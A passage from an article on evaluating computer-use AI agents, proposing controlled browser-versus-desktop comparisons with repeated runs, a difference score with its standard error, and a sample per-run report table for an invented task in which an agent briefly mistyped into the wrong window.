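A comparison of the web and desktop forms of a task must use the same model, harness, screen resolution, scaling, step limit and scoring for both, and the agent should work from screenshots and coordinates in each. Programs with nearly identical web and desktop versions would be ideal, because a different layout could affect the result as much as the move to the desktop. People should try both forms first to confirm that they are about equally difficult.

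Each task needs several runs in each form. Researchers already use repeated runs to test smaller changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, compares three runs with an original instruction and three with a clarified one. If the agent succeeds in b_i of k browser runs and d_i of k desktop runs on task i, the average difference over n tasks is:

D = (1/n) Σ (d_i − b_i)/k

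A D of −0.12 means that the agent succeeded 12 percentage points less often on the desktop. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, in both forms. With one run per form, D has a standard error of 6.5 points from chance alone, so a drop of 12 points would be only just convincing. With five runs per form, the standard error falls to 2.9 points. More runs don't make up for a narrow choice of tasks, so the 100 tasks should cover many programs.

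Two more desktop versions would help explain a drop in score. In one, numbered marks replace coordinates, which removes most of the pointing. In the other, the harness brings the named window to the front before each action, which removes many focus errors. If marks reduce the drop from 12 points to 5, pointing probably accounts for much of it. The two effects may overlap, since a misclick can also cause a focus error. Evaluators could count those cases in the logs.

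Running the test on several agents would also show whether browser scores predict desktop rankings. If every agent lost about 12 points, browser scores would rank the agents correctly but overstate their desktop success rates. If one agent lost 2 points and another lost 30, a small lead in the browser would be weak evidence for which to use on a desktop.

### A report for one run

The table shows how the invented run with the contract would look under these rules. The agent clicked six times and used the keyboard four times, counting the repeated Ctrl+Z as one use.

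| Item | Result | Status of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Passed: the correct date is in the saved agenda | In use |
| Unwanted lasting changes | None | In use on some benchmarks |
| Checkpoints | 4 of 4, score 1.0 | In use |
| Display | 1920 × 1080, 100% scaling | In use |
| Clicks | 4 hits, 1 harmless miss, 1 wrong control, 0 harmful | Proposed |
| Misses by target size | 2 of 3 on targets under 24 pixels, 0 of 3 on larger ones | Proposed |
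| Keyboard input | 1 of 4 uses went to the wrong window: 13 characters in contract.odt | Proposed |
| Recovery | The agent removed all the text in the next step | Partly in use |
| Transfer | Date read, arrived intact and saved; email unchanged | Partly in use |
| Repeated actions without effect | None | Proposed, not validated |
| Critical-window slack | Not applicable | Proposed |
| Method | Mouse and keyboard, no scripts | Proposed |

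The first three rows would be the same for an agent that made no mistakes. The rows on clicks and keyboard input show that this agent typed into a contract. Target size may be the reason, since both misses were on the narrow strip of the agenda window. Two misses are too few to establish a pattern, but the same breakdown over a few hundred runs would show whether the agent has trouble with small targets or was unlucky in this run.
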